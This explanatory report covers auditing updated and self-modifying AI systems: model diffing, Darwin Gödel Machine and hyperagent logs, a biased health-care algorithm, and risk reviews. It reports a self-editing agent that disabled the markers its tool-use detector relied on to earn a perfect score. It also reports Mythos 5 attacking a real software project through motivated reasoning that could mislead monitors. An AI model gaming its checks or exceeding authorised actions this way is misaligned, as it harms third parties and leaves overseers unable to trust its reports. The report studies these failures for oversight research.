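Narrow fine-tuning is especially hard for a crosscoder because the change is small and may show up only in a few texts, so ignoring it adds little to the error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term that rewards the crosscoder for predicting the change itself:

‖(b − a) − Σ fᵢ(nᵢ − oᵢ)‖²

The sum excludes the 20% of features reserved for both versions, so the shared features cannot account for the difference. The researchers also make the difference easier to see by collecting each version's answers to general questions and having both versions read all of the answers.

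The researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten models with planted behaviours, of the same four kinds as in the narrow fine-tuning study. For each model, they inspected the three features that looked most exclusive to the new version. They counted a method as successful if adding or subtracting one of these features changed the planted behaviour as expected and the texts that most activated that feature were consistent with the training. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, the method with reserved shared features on six, and two simpler crosscoders on four or five.

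One of the ten models had learned, incorrectly, that Kansas voters approved an abortion amendment that they actually rejected. Adding the feature for this claim made even the old version endorse it, and subtracting the feature suppressed the claim. In the models trained on harmful advice, one feature controlled harmful answers and another controlled refusals. A separate language model guessed the purpose of the training from the features about as well as the agent that used subtraction, except for the model that expressed a love of cats.

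These results are encouraging, but the researchers knew what they had planted when they judged success. By default, they also trained the crosscoder partly on the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor would rarely have. Kassem and colleagues say that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

Comparing a model with an identical copy tested the method for false alarms. All values of r fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method found no false difference. A harder test would compare a model before and after ordinary training, with no planted change, because a real update always changes something.

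### Models from different companies

A developer may replace a model with one of a different design, so that the two have no common starting point. For this case, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) divides the features into one group that describes both models and two groups that can each describe only one. A feature found in only one model is therefore not at a disadvantage for failing to describe the other.

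The researchers compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. Both Chinese models had a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, but it answered more truthfully when they suppressed the feature and produced propaganda when they amplified it. Llama had a feature for claims of American superiority. GPT-OSS had one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, and amplifying it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

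The copyright feature is the best evidence that such comparisons can find things nobody was looking for. Jiralerspong and Bricken had expected political differences because of earlier research, but did not know about this one. They had to sift through many features to find it, because most of those the method marked as exclusive did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also varied between training runs. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs of the comparison between Llama and Qwen, and the American one in four. More specific features, such as one for Taiwan's status, appeared in only two or three.

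A feature exclusive to one model also does not prove that the other model cannot represent the same concept. Llama can represent the Chinese Communist Party's views, but it has no single direction that corresponds to Qwen's. The method does not show whether a developer trained the behaviour deliberately or the model picked it up from its data. In early trials on successive versions of one model, the comparison that matters for updates, the method sometimes had difficulty isolating the differences.

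Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the comparison to produce leads and then testing each one. They suggest it might have caught the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, though nobody has shown that it would have. Developers have begun to use model diffing. Anthropic used it to follow how Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned during training to recognise tests. But in March 2026, Anthropic said it had not yet applied the three-group method to frontier models.

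This kind of search may not require reading the model's internals. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that a language model describing behavioural differences in plain words did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, though its descriptions were usually more abstract.

### Planted behaviours may be too easy to find

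Most of this evidence comes from models trained on one narrow subject, and such models may be unusually easy to interpret. The narrow fine-tuning study raises this objection to its own results. When it compared models before and after ordinary chat tuning, which covers many subjects, subtraction found little or nothing. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning documents also weakened the traces, and the effect was clear even at one part ordinary text to ten parts fine-tuning documents. With equal parts, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5.

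In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) examined the problem more systematically by planting three harmless behaviours in two small models, Olmo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. The behaviours were false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods. Six trained a finished model on example conversations, documents, or pairs of better and worse answers, each with and without unrelated data. The seventh was more realistic, because it mixed the behaviour into the ordinary data for one stage of Olmo's post-training.

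A stronger behaviour is easier to detect, so the researchers adjusted the training until the model versions trained for each behaviour showed it about equally often. They then tried four tools, including subtraction and an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations.

The results depended heavily on the training method, and the methods ranked differently for different behaviours. Most consistently, the realistic method produced models among the hardest to interpret. Changing the source of the training examples also affected the results, but shuffling their order made little difference.

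The researchers then trained new models on the outputs of the ones with planted behaviours, a process called distillation. The activation oracle identified the behaviour in 41.1% of attempts on the original models, but only 16.3% on the new ones. When the original had learned from pairs of better and worse answers, the figure was 5.6%. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training examples have an unnatural style that leaves extra traces. A model that learns from another model's ordinary answers picks up the behaviour without the style.

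This result is discouraging for self-modifying systems, many of which train on model-written text. The setups are not identical, though, because the researchers always used different base models for the original and the copy, whereas a system that trains on its own outputs starts from its own weights.

Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect here. In eight comparisons using the activation oracle, it made the behaviour harder to find in two, easier in two and made little difference in four. These results may differ from those of the narrow fine-tuning study partly because of the strength of the behaviour. In that study, mixing also made some models, especially Llama, learn the false facts less well, while Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the behaviour roughly constant.

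The objection does not apply equally to every method, because Szablewski and colleagues did not test crosscoders or Diff Mining. They used models with only about a billion weights, and found that tools generally worked better with an earlier version for comparison. Still, a high score on models with narrow planted behaviours is weak evidence that a tool would explain a normal update. Most of the planted behaviours also involved distinctive vocabulary, such as words about cakes or submarines. A model that had begun to mark down applicants from certain postcodes might not use any distinctive words.

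### What a comparison needs and what it leaves out

All these methods require the earlier version of the model. Szablewski and colleagues point out that many frontier models have no natural counterpart to compare them with. A system that updates itself can be compared with its version from before the update, if somebody saved it. Subtraction and crosscoders also require access to both versions' activations. Diff Mining requires only the output scores, but it needs them for every token in the vocabulary, and both versions must divide text into the same tokens. Crosscoders take the most computation because researchers have to train one for each pair of models. Delta-Crosscoder used about 200 million tokens of text.

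A comparison shows only what changed, so it is most useful when people already trust the earlier version. If the lender's March and June models penalised the same postcodes to the same degree, even a perfect comparison would not reveal this penalty, and the lender would still need to test the June model's decisions.

Minder and colleagues also could not use crosscoders to tell whether a feature was new or an old one that had begun to respond to different texts. For example, a feature for neighbourhoods might have existed in March but become active on many more applications by June.

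It can also be hard to tell whether a change in the features comes from the new weights or the new data. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, starts with a sparse autoencoder for the old version and trains it further to see which features change. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the researchers introduce the fine-tuning data and the fine-tuned model separately before combining them. This helps separate their effects, but it requires the fine-tuning data and both versions of the model.

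Nightly comparisons can miss a slow drift, as outdated autoencoders can, and random variation makes the drift harder to see. Suppose the lender's model learns every night for 90 nights, and each update moves its activations by 0.01 along a direction for postcode and shifts them at random by about 0.05. On any one night, the random shift hides the steady one. Over 90 nights, the steady shift adds up to 0.9, while the random shifts partly cancel and come to about 0.05 × √90, or 0.47. Comparing the first version with the last could therefore reveal the drift.

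However, that comparison would not show when a change happened. If one update introduced a bias and a later one removed it, the first and last versions might look the same, even though the lender had wrongly rejected applicants in between. A recent narrow update can also dominate the comparison. In the narrow fine-tuning study, the agent identified the last subject a model had trained on about as well when the comparison also covered all of the model's chat tuning as when it covered only the narrow update. A signal that strong could hide broader changes from earlier updates.

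Saving the versions in between would help. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses crosscoders to follow features across many snapshots from a model's original training, and the same approach might work for later updates. With all 90 versions, the lender could also find the night of a sudden, lasting change in at most seven checks, by testing the middle version, then the middle of whichever half contained the change, and so on. If the bias had grown a little every night, no single update would explain it, and the lender would have to search three months of repayment records for the cause.

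## Records of agents that rewrite their own code

Agents that rewrite their own code avoid some of these difficulties, because each change is text that people can read, date and undo. Many also store a written reason for each change. If those reasons are accurate, these agents should be the easiest self-modifying systems to diagnose. Researchers have been able to check this on the Darwin Gödel Machine because its developers published its logs.

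### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own program. Unlike the Gödel machine it is named after, the agent tests each change instead of requiring a proof.

The language model inside the agent stays fixed, and only the scaffold around it changes. The first version had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each round then goes as follows:

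1. Choose a parent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. Pick a task that the parent failed, usually at random. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of the attempt and the test results.
3. Have o1 propose a change. Its instructions ask for a general improvement, not a fix for that one task.
4. Have the parent edit a copy of its own code to carry out the proposal. It does not see the failed task.
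5. Test the new version, called the child, on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well enough.
6. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c)

where s is the agent's score, c is the number of working children it already has, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). An agent that scores 40% and has three children gets a weight of 0.067, while one that scores 20% and has no children gets 0.047. Weak but unexplored versions therefore get a reasonable chance.

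After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports, up from 20% for the first version. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Many of the changes are easy to understand. One let the agent replace a chosen piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file, and another had it attempt a task several times and pick the best result.

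The agent cannot edit the program that chooses parents and maintains the archive. Zhang and colleagues present the archive as a traceable history that people can review. They also warn that repeated self-modification could produce increasingly complex logic that nobody can interpret.

### A perfect score without a solution

These records are valuable, but a reviewer could easily misread them. In one experiment, when the prompt became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model inside the agent, sometimes made up its tool use by writing a command and a result as ordinary text without running anything. In one log, it wrote that six tests had passed when it had not run any.

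The researchers had the system work on stopping the model from writing text that imitated a tool call instead of using the tool. Whenever the agent really used a tool, the scaffold put special markers in the log. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, that text was an imitation. Each version could score one point for avoiding detected imitations and up to one more for using tools in every call to the model, averaged over three tasks. The researchers hid the detection code from the agent because it gamed the score more often when it could see the code.

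In a run of 150 rounds, version 96 scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool use and then tried several remedies, such as deleting invented tool calls from the output. Version 114 scored a perfect 2 after two edits in its line of descent. The second edit stopped the scaffold from writing the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. This left the detector with nothing to find but didn't fix the underlying problem.

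A comment in the edited code gives the purpose of the change as "Use structured format instead of text markers". This is accurate but sounds like routine tidying. Only someone who knew that the detector depended on the markers would see from it why the score had jumped. The researchers were able to diagnose the failure from the code change itself.

An agent that can edit its own logging can also destroy evidence. In *Exo*, Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by splitting an agent into two layers. The agent can rewrite its tools, its instructions and the rules for using its memory, even mid-task. But every message, tool call and result goes into a history that the agent can add to but not erase. An edit like version 114's could not remove the real tool calls from that history.

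In Exo, a separate program decides whether a new version may replace the current one. By default it checks only that the new version builds, so a version that games its score could still pass. Krentsel and colleagues acknowledge that their protections do not guarantee better behaviour.

### Whether the reason for an edit explains its benefit

The Darwin Gödel Machine's logs link most edits to a failed task and a written proposal. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Rong He (2026) tested whether a successful line of descent is a series of correct diagnoses, each followed by a repair. He used the public logs of six runs, including runs in which the developers had removed part of the system for comparison.

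The test relies on the failed task being chosen at random. If reading about a failure leads to an edit that addresses it, the child should solve that task more often than the other tasks its parent failed. Suppose a parent failed 40 tasks and its child solves 4 of them. If the choice of task made no difference, the chance that the chosen task is among those 4 would be 10%. The sum of these chances over all edits is the number of repairs to expect if the failure had no influence on the edit.

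Of the 145 modifications that He could test, 12 (8.3%) produced a child that solved the task that had prompted the edit, compared with an expected 16.4. Children solved 11.6% of their parents' other failures. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two rates runs from −8.2 to +2.0 percentage points, so there is no sign in the logs that edits were aimed at the failures that prompted them. By He's estimate, the test had an 89% chance of detecting an advantage of 8 points, but it could have missed a smaller one.

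The proposals suggest one reason for this result. In one run, three failures from two software projects led to the same proposal, which was to let the agent edit a range of lines instead of a whole file. The change is sensible, but it depended little on the particular failure. An investigator who looked up the reason for the edit would find a detailed account of one bug, even though a different bug would have led to the same change.

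Even if edits were not aimed at particular failures, selection among them could still have raised the scores. A typical edit in the main SWE-bench run repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. Suppose each edit is equally likely to raise or lower an agent's score by 6 percentage points, so that the average effect is zero. Among ten edits to the same agent, at least one will almost certainly raise the score. If the system builds on that one each time, the score rises from 20% to 50% after five such rounds.

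He simulated the runs in more detail, using edits with an average effect of zero and the system's own rules for choosing parents. The median best score was 51%, compared with 50% in the real run. In a simulation without the archive, where each working child replaced its parent, the median was 24%, compared with 23% in the corresponding real run. Selection could therefore have produced the rise, but the simulations don't establish that it did. The match is also weaker evidence than it looks, because He took the spread of the edits' effects and the share of children that worked from the real runs.

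Zhang and colleagues compared their system with one in which the original agent made every edit, and found that letting agents edit themselves led to higher scores. They attribute this to agents getting better at improving themselves. A separate analysis found that better agents did not make more beneficial edits. However, 49% of attempts on SWE-bench produced a working new agent when agents edited themselves, compared with 33% when the original agent did the editing. Self-editing may therefore have helped mainly by producing more working agents to select from.

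For an edit in the winning agent's lineage, the proposal records why the system tried it, and the test scores show why the system kept its descendants. Finding out whether the edit helped, and why, takes a further experiment, such as removing it and rerunning the tests.

### Feedback that does direct an edit

He's test cannot detect even a perfect diagnosis if the edit fixes a cause shared by all of the parent's failures, because the edit would repair them all at the same rate. The request for general improvements makes such edits more likely. He replies that even a general edit should be more likely to repair the failure that prompted it, unless every failure has the same cause. The logs also come from a single system running on models from 2024, and the developers tested each agent only once.

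In controlled experiments with two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, He tested whether feedback can direct an edit under better conditions. Each model revised its own written instructions after seeing a question it had got wrong and the correct answer. The question shown was either the target question or another failure from the same category. Qwen's repair rate on the target question was 20 percentage points higher when it saw the target itself. Phi's was 7 points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant.

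Relevant feedback can therefore direct an edit, at least in one model. Unlike in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model doing the editing saw the failure directly. The tasks and models also differed, so the experiments cannot show which difference mattered.

Repairing the target did not always improve the agent. In an earlier experiment, Qwen revised sound instructions. Its revisions fixed 52% of the failures it had seen and 27% of the others, but its overall accuracy fell by 19 points. Many of the new errors arose because Qwen had rewritten a line that controlled the length and format of its answers.

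In another version of this experiment, He planted faulty rules in the instructions so that the model's diagnoses could be compared with a known cause. One rule required numbers to be written as words, so the model lost marks for answering "five" instead of "5". Six of the 12 diagnoses of these failures stated that the model had not followed the rule, when following it had caused the error. Nothing in the wording of these six showed that they were wrong. None of the 12 revisions fixed the problem, and two made the rule stricter. Results were better for a rule about rounding, where 5 of 6 diagnoses correctly stated that the model had rounded when it should not have, and all five revisions repaired the failure. The model and the number of cases were small, and only one person classified the diagnoses.

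Knowing a fault's location helped even without a relevant failure to examine. When He showed Qwen an unrelated failure but let it edit only the arithmetic instructions, its revisions repaired 65% of the new test questions that the rounding rule had spoiled, compared with 8% when it could rewrite everything.

### When the improvement procedure can change

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that turns a failure into a proposed change, and the agent cannot alter that step. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the program, including the meta agent itself. The meta agent's first instruction was only to modify any part of the code. The researchers did not let it change the scoring or, in their main experiments, how parents were chosen.

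On one task, predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper, accuracy on new papers rose from 0% to 71%. The first agent scored 0% because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from fixing that. The researchers then moved hyperagents trained on paper review and robotics to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. After 50 rounds, the typical best score was 63%, compared with 0% for runs that began with the original hyperagent. Moving only the meta agent produced a gain of 62 points, while moving only the task agent produced 10. The larger gain from the meta agent is good evidence that the procedure for making improvements had itself improved.

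The hyperagents also began keeping their own records. One wrote code to track scores across generations and store conclusions for later generations to consult. According to an entry about paper review, generation 55 was the most accurate, at 63%, but too harsh, while generation 64 was the best balanced, at 61%. According to a later entry, generation 66 fell to 52% and accepted 94% of papers because the previous generation had overcorrected.

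These notes resemble an engineer's notebook and would save an investigator a lot of time, but they are hypotheses that the agent may never have tested. An acceptance rate of 94% is clearly a problem, but if each accuracy figure came from 100 papers, chance could easily explain the difference between 63% and 61%. Later generations could then build on a difference that was only noise.

A change to the improvement procedure can invalidate earlier checks. Suppose a reviewer approves a coding agent whose meta agent tests every edit three times before relying on the result. The meta agent later cuts this to one test to save money. The task agent has not changed and would pass the same review, but every future edit will rest on weaker evidence than the three tests the reviewer approved.

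Pu and colleagues therefore recommend repeating checks once the new procedure has produced further updates. If the system has changed its logging, someone should confirm that the logs still capture what reviewers need. If it has changed its permissions, someone should retest whether people can stop it and reverse its changes. They also recommend keeping final approval and the means of recovery outside anything the system can edit. They note that unsafe instructions can persist through later generations.

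In these experiments, Zhang and colleagues logged every prompt, code change and failure, and released the logs for auditing. They warn that self-improving systems could still evolve much faster than people can audit them.

### Readable edits and unreadable weights

Krentsel and colleagues call their agent's adaptations interpretable because they appear as explicit code changes that developers can inspect. This is an advantage over retraining because a list of edits shows exactly which lines changed and when, while model diffing often identifies only the general subject of a change. People can also undo one edit and leave the others in place.

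Suppose the lender used an agent that writes its own instructions, and the agent added a line asking for extra documents from anyone who had moved house twice in a year. An investigator could delete the line from a copy of the agent and repeat the counterfactual tests on postcode. If the effect of postcode disappeared, the line was responsible for it. The parts of a change to a network's weights are rarely this easy to separate. However, the line mentions neither postcode nor race, so someone who only read it might never suspect a bias.

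The effect of an edit also depends on the language model the agent uses. Zhang and colleagues took the best agent from the SWE-bench run, which had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and tried its code with two other models.

| Model inside the agent | Original code | Evolved code | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |
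| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |

The edits were identical in all three cases, but they helped one model four times as much as another. Nobody could have predicted this from the code alone, because the scaffold is readable code that calls a network people can't read, and the difference comes from how each model uses that code. If the lender's agent switched to a new model, its instructions about applicants could have different effects with the same wording.

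Undoing edits one at a time is also slower than it sounds. He estimates that the difference between a parent's score and its child's could vary by about 3.3 points by chance alone. Measuring the effect of one edit to within a point either way would take more than 40 tests of each version. Edits can also depend on each other. For example, a tool added in one edit may be useless without an instruction added in another, and a line of descent with 20 edits contains 190 pairs.

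Finally, the records have to match the running system. Pu and colleagues point out that an agent's behaviour can drift as its library of stored skills grows, even if its model stays the same. If a reviewer approved the code but not the skills, the history they read could be accurate but cover only part of the agent.

A readable code edit is much easier to locate and reverse than a change to the weights. But an investigator can predict little about its effects from reading it, and still has to test the agent's decisions.

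### What researchers have tested across generations

Most studies of self-improving systems measure whether scores go up. In an October 2026 survey, Pu and colleagues examine what else researchers have tested. They cite a review of 26 studies that claim to improve a system's method of improving itself. Only four of those studies compared the earlier and later methods from the same starting point with the same budget. Without that comparison, a later method can look better only because it started with a better agent.

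Pu and colleagues propose a fairer test, in which researchers would copy a system at one point in its history and let one copy continue with the old method and the other with the new. Both copies would have the same tasks and resources, and neither could revise its method during the test. *Hyperagents* similarly kept each meta agent fixed while it worked on mathematics grading.

Some studies in the survey examine what later versions of a system inherit. The benchmark EvoPathBench switches off inherited material, such as stored skills, to see how much a system's performance depends on it. A written reason does not provide this kind of evidence. The method HGM-Dual records each edit with the improvements and failures that researchers measured afterwards, so that later proposals can draw on the results of earlier edits as well as their intended effects.

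Other studies show why a system's own records need an outside check. In one, agents kept doing well on tests they had written themselves while doing worse on tests hidden from them. Another, SEABench, compared personal assistants that adapted over time with assistants that did not. Some initially useful adaptations later led to safety and privacy failures.

There is much less evidence on bias, and little research on whether a fair agent stays fair after many edits to its own code. Pu and colleagues examined six studies of systems that reuse a revised improvement method, and found more direct evidence about capability than about whether the systems kept to their constraints or people could still intervene. They list fairness across versions among the priorities for further evaluation.

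### How far AI development is automated

AI companies already use AI to write much of the code behind their next models. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The company's typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

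In one project, Claude agents ran experiments on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the stronger model's performance with weak supervision and its performance with correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in a total of 800 hours of work. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

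Anthropic says that it has not reached full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system would design and build its own successor without people. Its staff still choose the goals and decide which results to trust, so the present arrangement is closer to a self-modifying system with people in the loop. It involves changes to both code and weights, since the code helps produce the weights, and only the code is human-readable.

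Readable code is an advantage only if someone has time to read it, and human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. One employee described days when everything breaks for no apparent reason and said, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". The company now has Claude check each proposed change before it is merged. Anthropic tested this check on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website, claude.ai.

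## Deployed systems: tracing failures and disclosing updates

When a commercial system fails, outside investigators rarely have a record like the Darwin Gödel Machine's edit history, and most can see only the system's decisions. A study of an American health-care algorithm shows how much more they can learn with access to the data behind the decisions and the outcome the system predicts.

### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

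Many American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing care and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to find the patients who should benefit most. By industry estimates, they apply these tools to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest of these tools, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at an academic hospital. The algorithm gives each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

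The researchers compared the health of Black and White patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold for automatic selection with sicker Black patients below it until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

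Two other checks would have missed this bias. A counterfactual test that changed only the patient's race would have left the score unchanged, because the algorithm does not use race as an input. Comparing the scores with the outcome the algorithm predicts, the patient's medical costs in the following year, would have shown little difference between Black and White patients. At the median score, those costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with patients' health.

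Obermeyer and colleagues could also identify the cause of the bias because they knew that the algorithm predicted cost. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. The researchers point to barriers that poorer patients face in getting care, and to problems of trust and discrimination in the health system. Because the hospital spends less on Black patients who are equally ill, an algorithm that predicts cost accurately will underestimate how ill they are.

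To test this explanation, the researchers trained three new models in the same way but had each predict a different outcome. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Outcome predicted | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
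| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the outcome nearly doubled the Black share of the group, which is strong evidence of the cause. A feature attribution would have helped much less. It might have correctly shown that low past spending reduced a patient's score, but the reader would still have needed to know that spending understates illness among Black patients. The people who saw "Bryn Mawr College" on a chart of loan decisions lacked that kind of background knowledge.

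The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed the predicted outcome to an index of health and cost, without changing the inputs or the training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors' review had done little to correct the bias. Of the patients who enrolled in the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random from those with similar scores, the Black share would have been 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

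Medical records revealed this bias, and information about the algorithm's design pointed to its cause, so nobody had to interpret the model's internals to find either. Obermeyer and colleagues say that without an algorithm's training data, objective and prediction method, researchers can only guess why a disparity arises. Their study is therefore a good argument for transparency, but not for post hoc explanations.

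### Replaying a test that went wrong

An agent's failure can be harder to trace because no single prediction accounts for the agent's many steps. On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. During a cybersecurity exercise, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had acted against a real, unrelated software project. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations.

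In its reasoning, the model had treated the project's maintainer, the person in charge of the code, as part of the simulation. It might have made an honest mistake because it lacked information, or it might have carried on whatever it knew. The original log could not settle this. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, therefore replayed the incident with changes:

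1. They stopped the log just before a key action and condensed the model's earlier work into a summary, as agents routinely do during long tasks.
2. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet connection was real.
3. They let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet. Separately, they asked it whether the maintainer was real and whether the attack was within the rules.

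From about four additions onward, the model usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it went ahead in every run, so missing information cannot explain the behaviour. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it went ahead in only 3 of 25 runs. This drop suggests that the model took in the summary, so it had probably not overlooked the other additions.

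Järviniemi and colleagues also doubt that Mythos 5 reasoned badly because it lacked ability. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument about the maintainer. In one, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such files. Mythos 5 made more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did. Every invalid argument favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have let the model continue the task. The researchers take this as evidence of motivated reasoning.

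The problem was not unique to one model. In the replays, six of the seven models tested often continued after reading the summaries, even though they said, when asked about the same summaries, that an attack would harm a real person. The rates may depend heavily on where a replay starts. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, in Anthropic's own replays from one point in the log, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time and three other models did so 0 to 13% of the time.

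None of this establishes why training produced such a model. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured finishing tasks, and that the model's training in good conduct affected its answers to direct questions more than its actions during long tasks. They could not test either idea because they had no information about the training process. Their evidence came from behaviour, logs and the model's own words rather than its activations.

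They could not independently check what the model said, and its reasoning was often incomplete. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Even reasoning that did cover harm could mislead a monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its own monitor would probably have missed a similar incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

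Anthropic's newer models behaved much better in a separate evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. However, the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that the scenarios were tests of their alignment, meaning whether they act as people intend. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers could not tell whether the newer models had become better behaved or better at recognising tests.

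Logs also help only if investigators search the right ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for other cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while preparing material for an outside evaluator, staff came across a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

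### A judgement based on limited capabilities

After an incident, investigators at least know what they are trying to explain. Developers also have to judge whether a model has dangerous tendencies that have not yet caused any harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes the case that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models is low. Misaligned here means pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. The case combines several claims:

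- The models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly.
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has failed to notice, is very unlikely.
- Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from the milder kinds of misalignment.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed this case in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of the safeguards or the alignment training. By this argument, if a model could not carry out a catastrophic plan without being caught, the risk would be low even if nobody could explain what the model was trying to do.

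The reviewers found the evidence about the models' aims much weaker. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they depended on the company's account of its tests, its monitoring and anything it had learned from the models' internals. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but METR states that the company redacted nothing and that the conclusions did not change.

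An argument that relies on a model's limited capabilities weakens as models improve. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that its models may be better at acting covertly than it believes, and that capabilities could change suddenly with scale. Part of the case against hidden misalignment also rests on experience with earlier models, which a new version may not resemble.

In its review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, METR (2025) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 was low, partly because of the model's limited capabilities. In a March 2026 review of the risks from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) gave some weight to the public's use of the model for weeks without a major incident, a record that a newly updated model does not have.

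METR had access to far more private data for a November assessment of a different risk, that AI could speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A correct finding of low risk for one version can therefore give little assurance about the next.

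### When a familiar system starts behaving differently

Most people who use a changing system rely on experience to judge when to trust it, and an update can make that experience misleading. The philosopher Joshua Hatherley introduced the term "update opacity" for this problem in 2025. It covers cases in which even experts cannot say why the same input now gets a different output. The lender's June approval is an example if the lender's own experts cannot explain why the decision changed.

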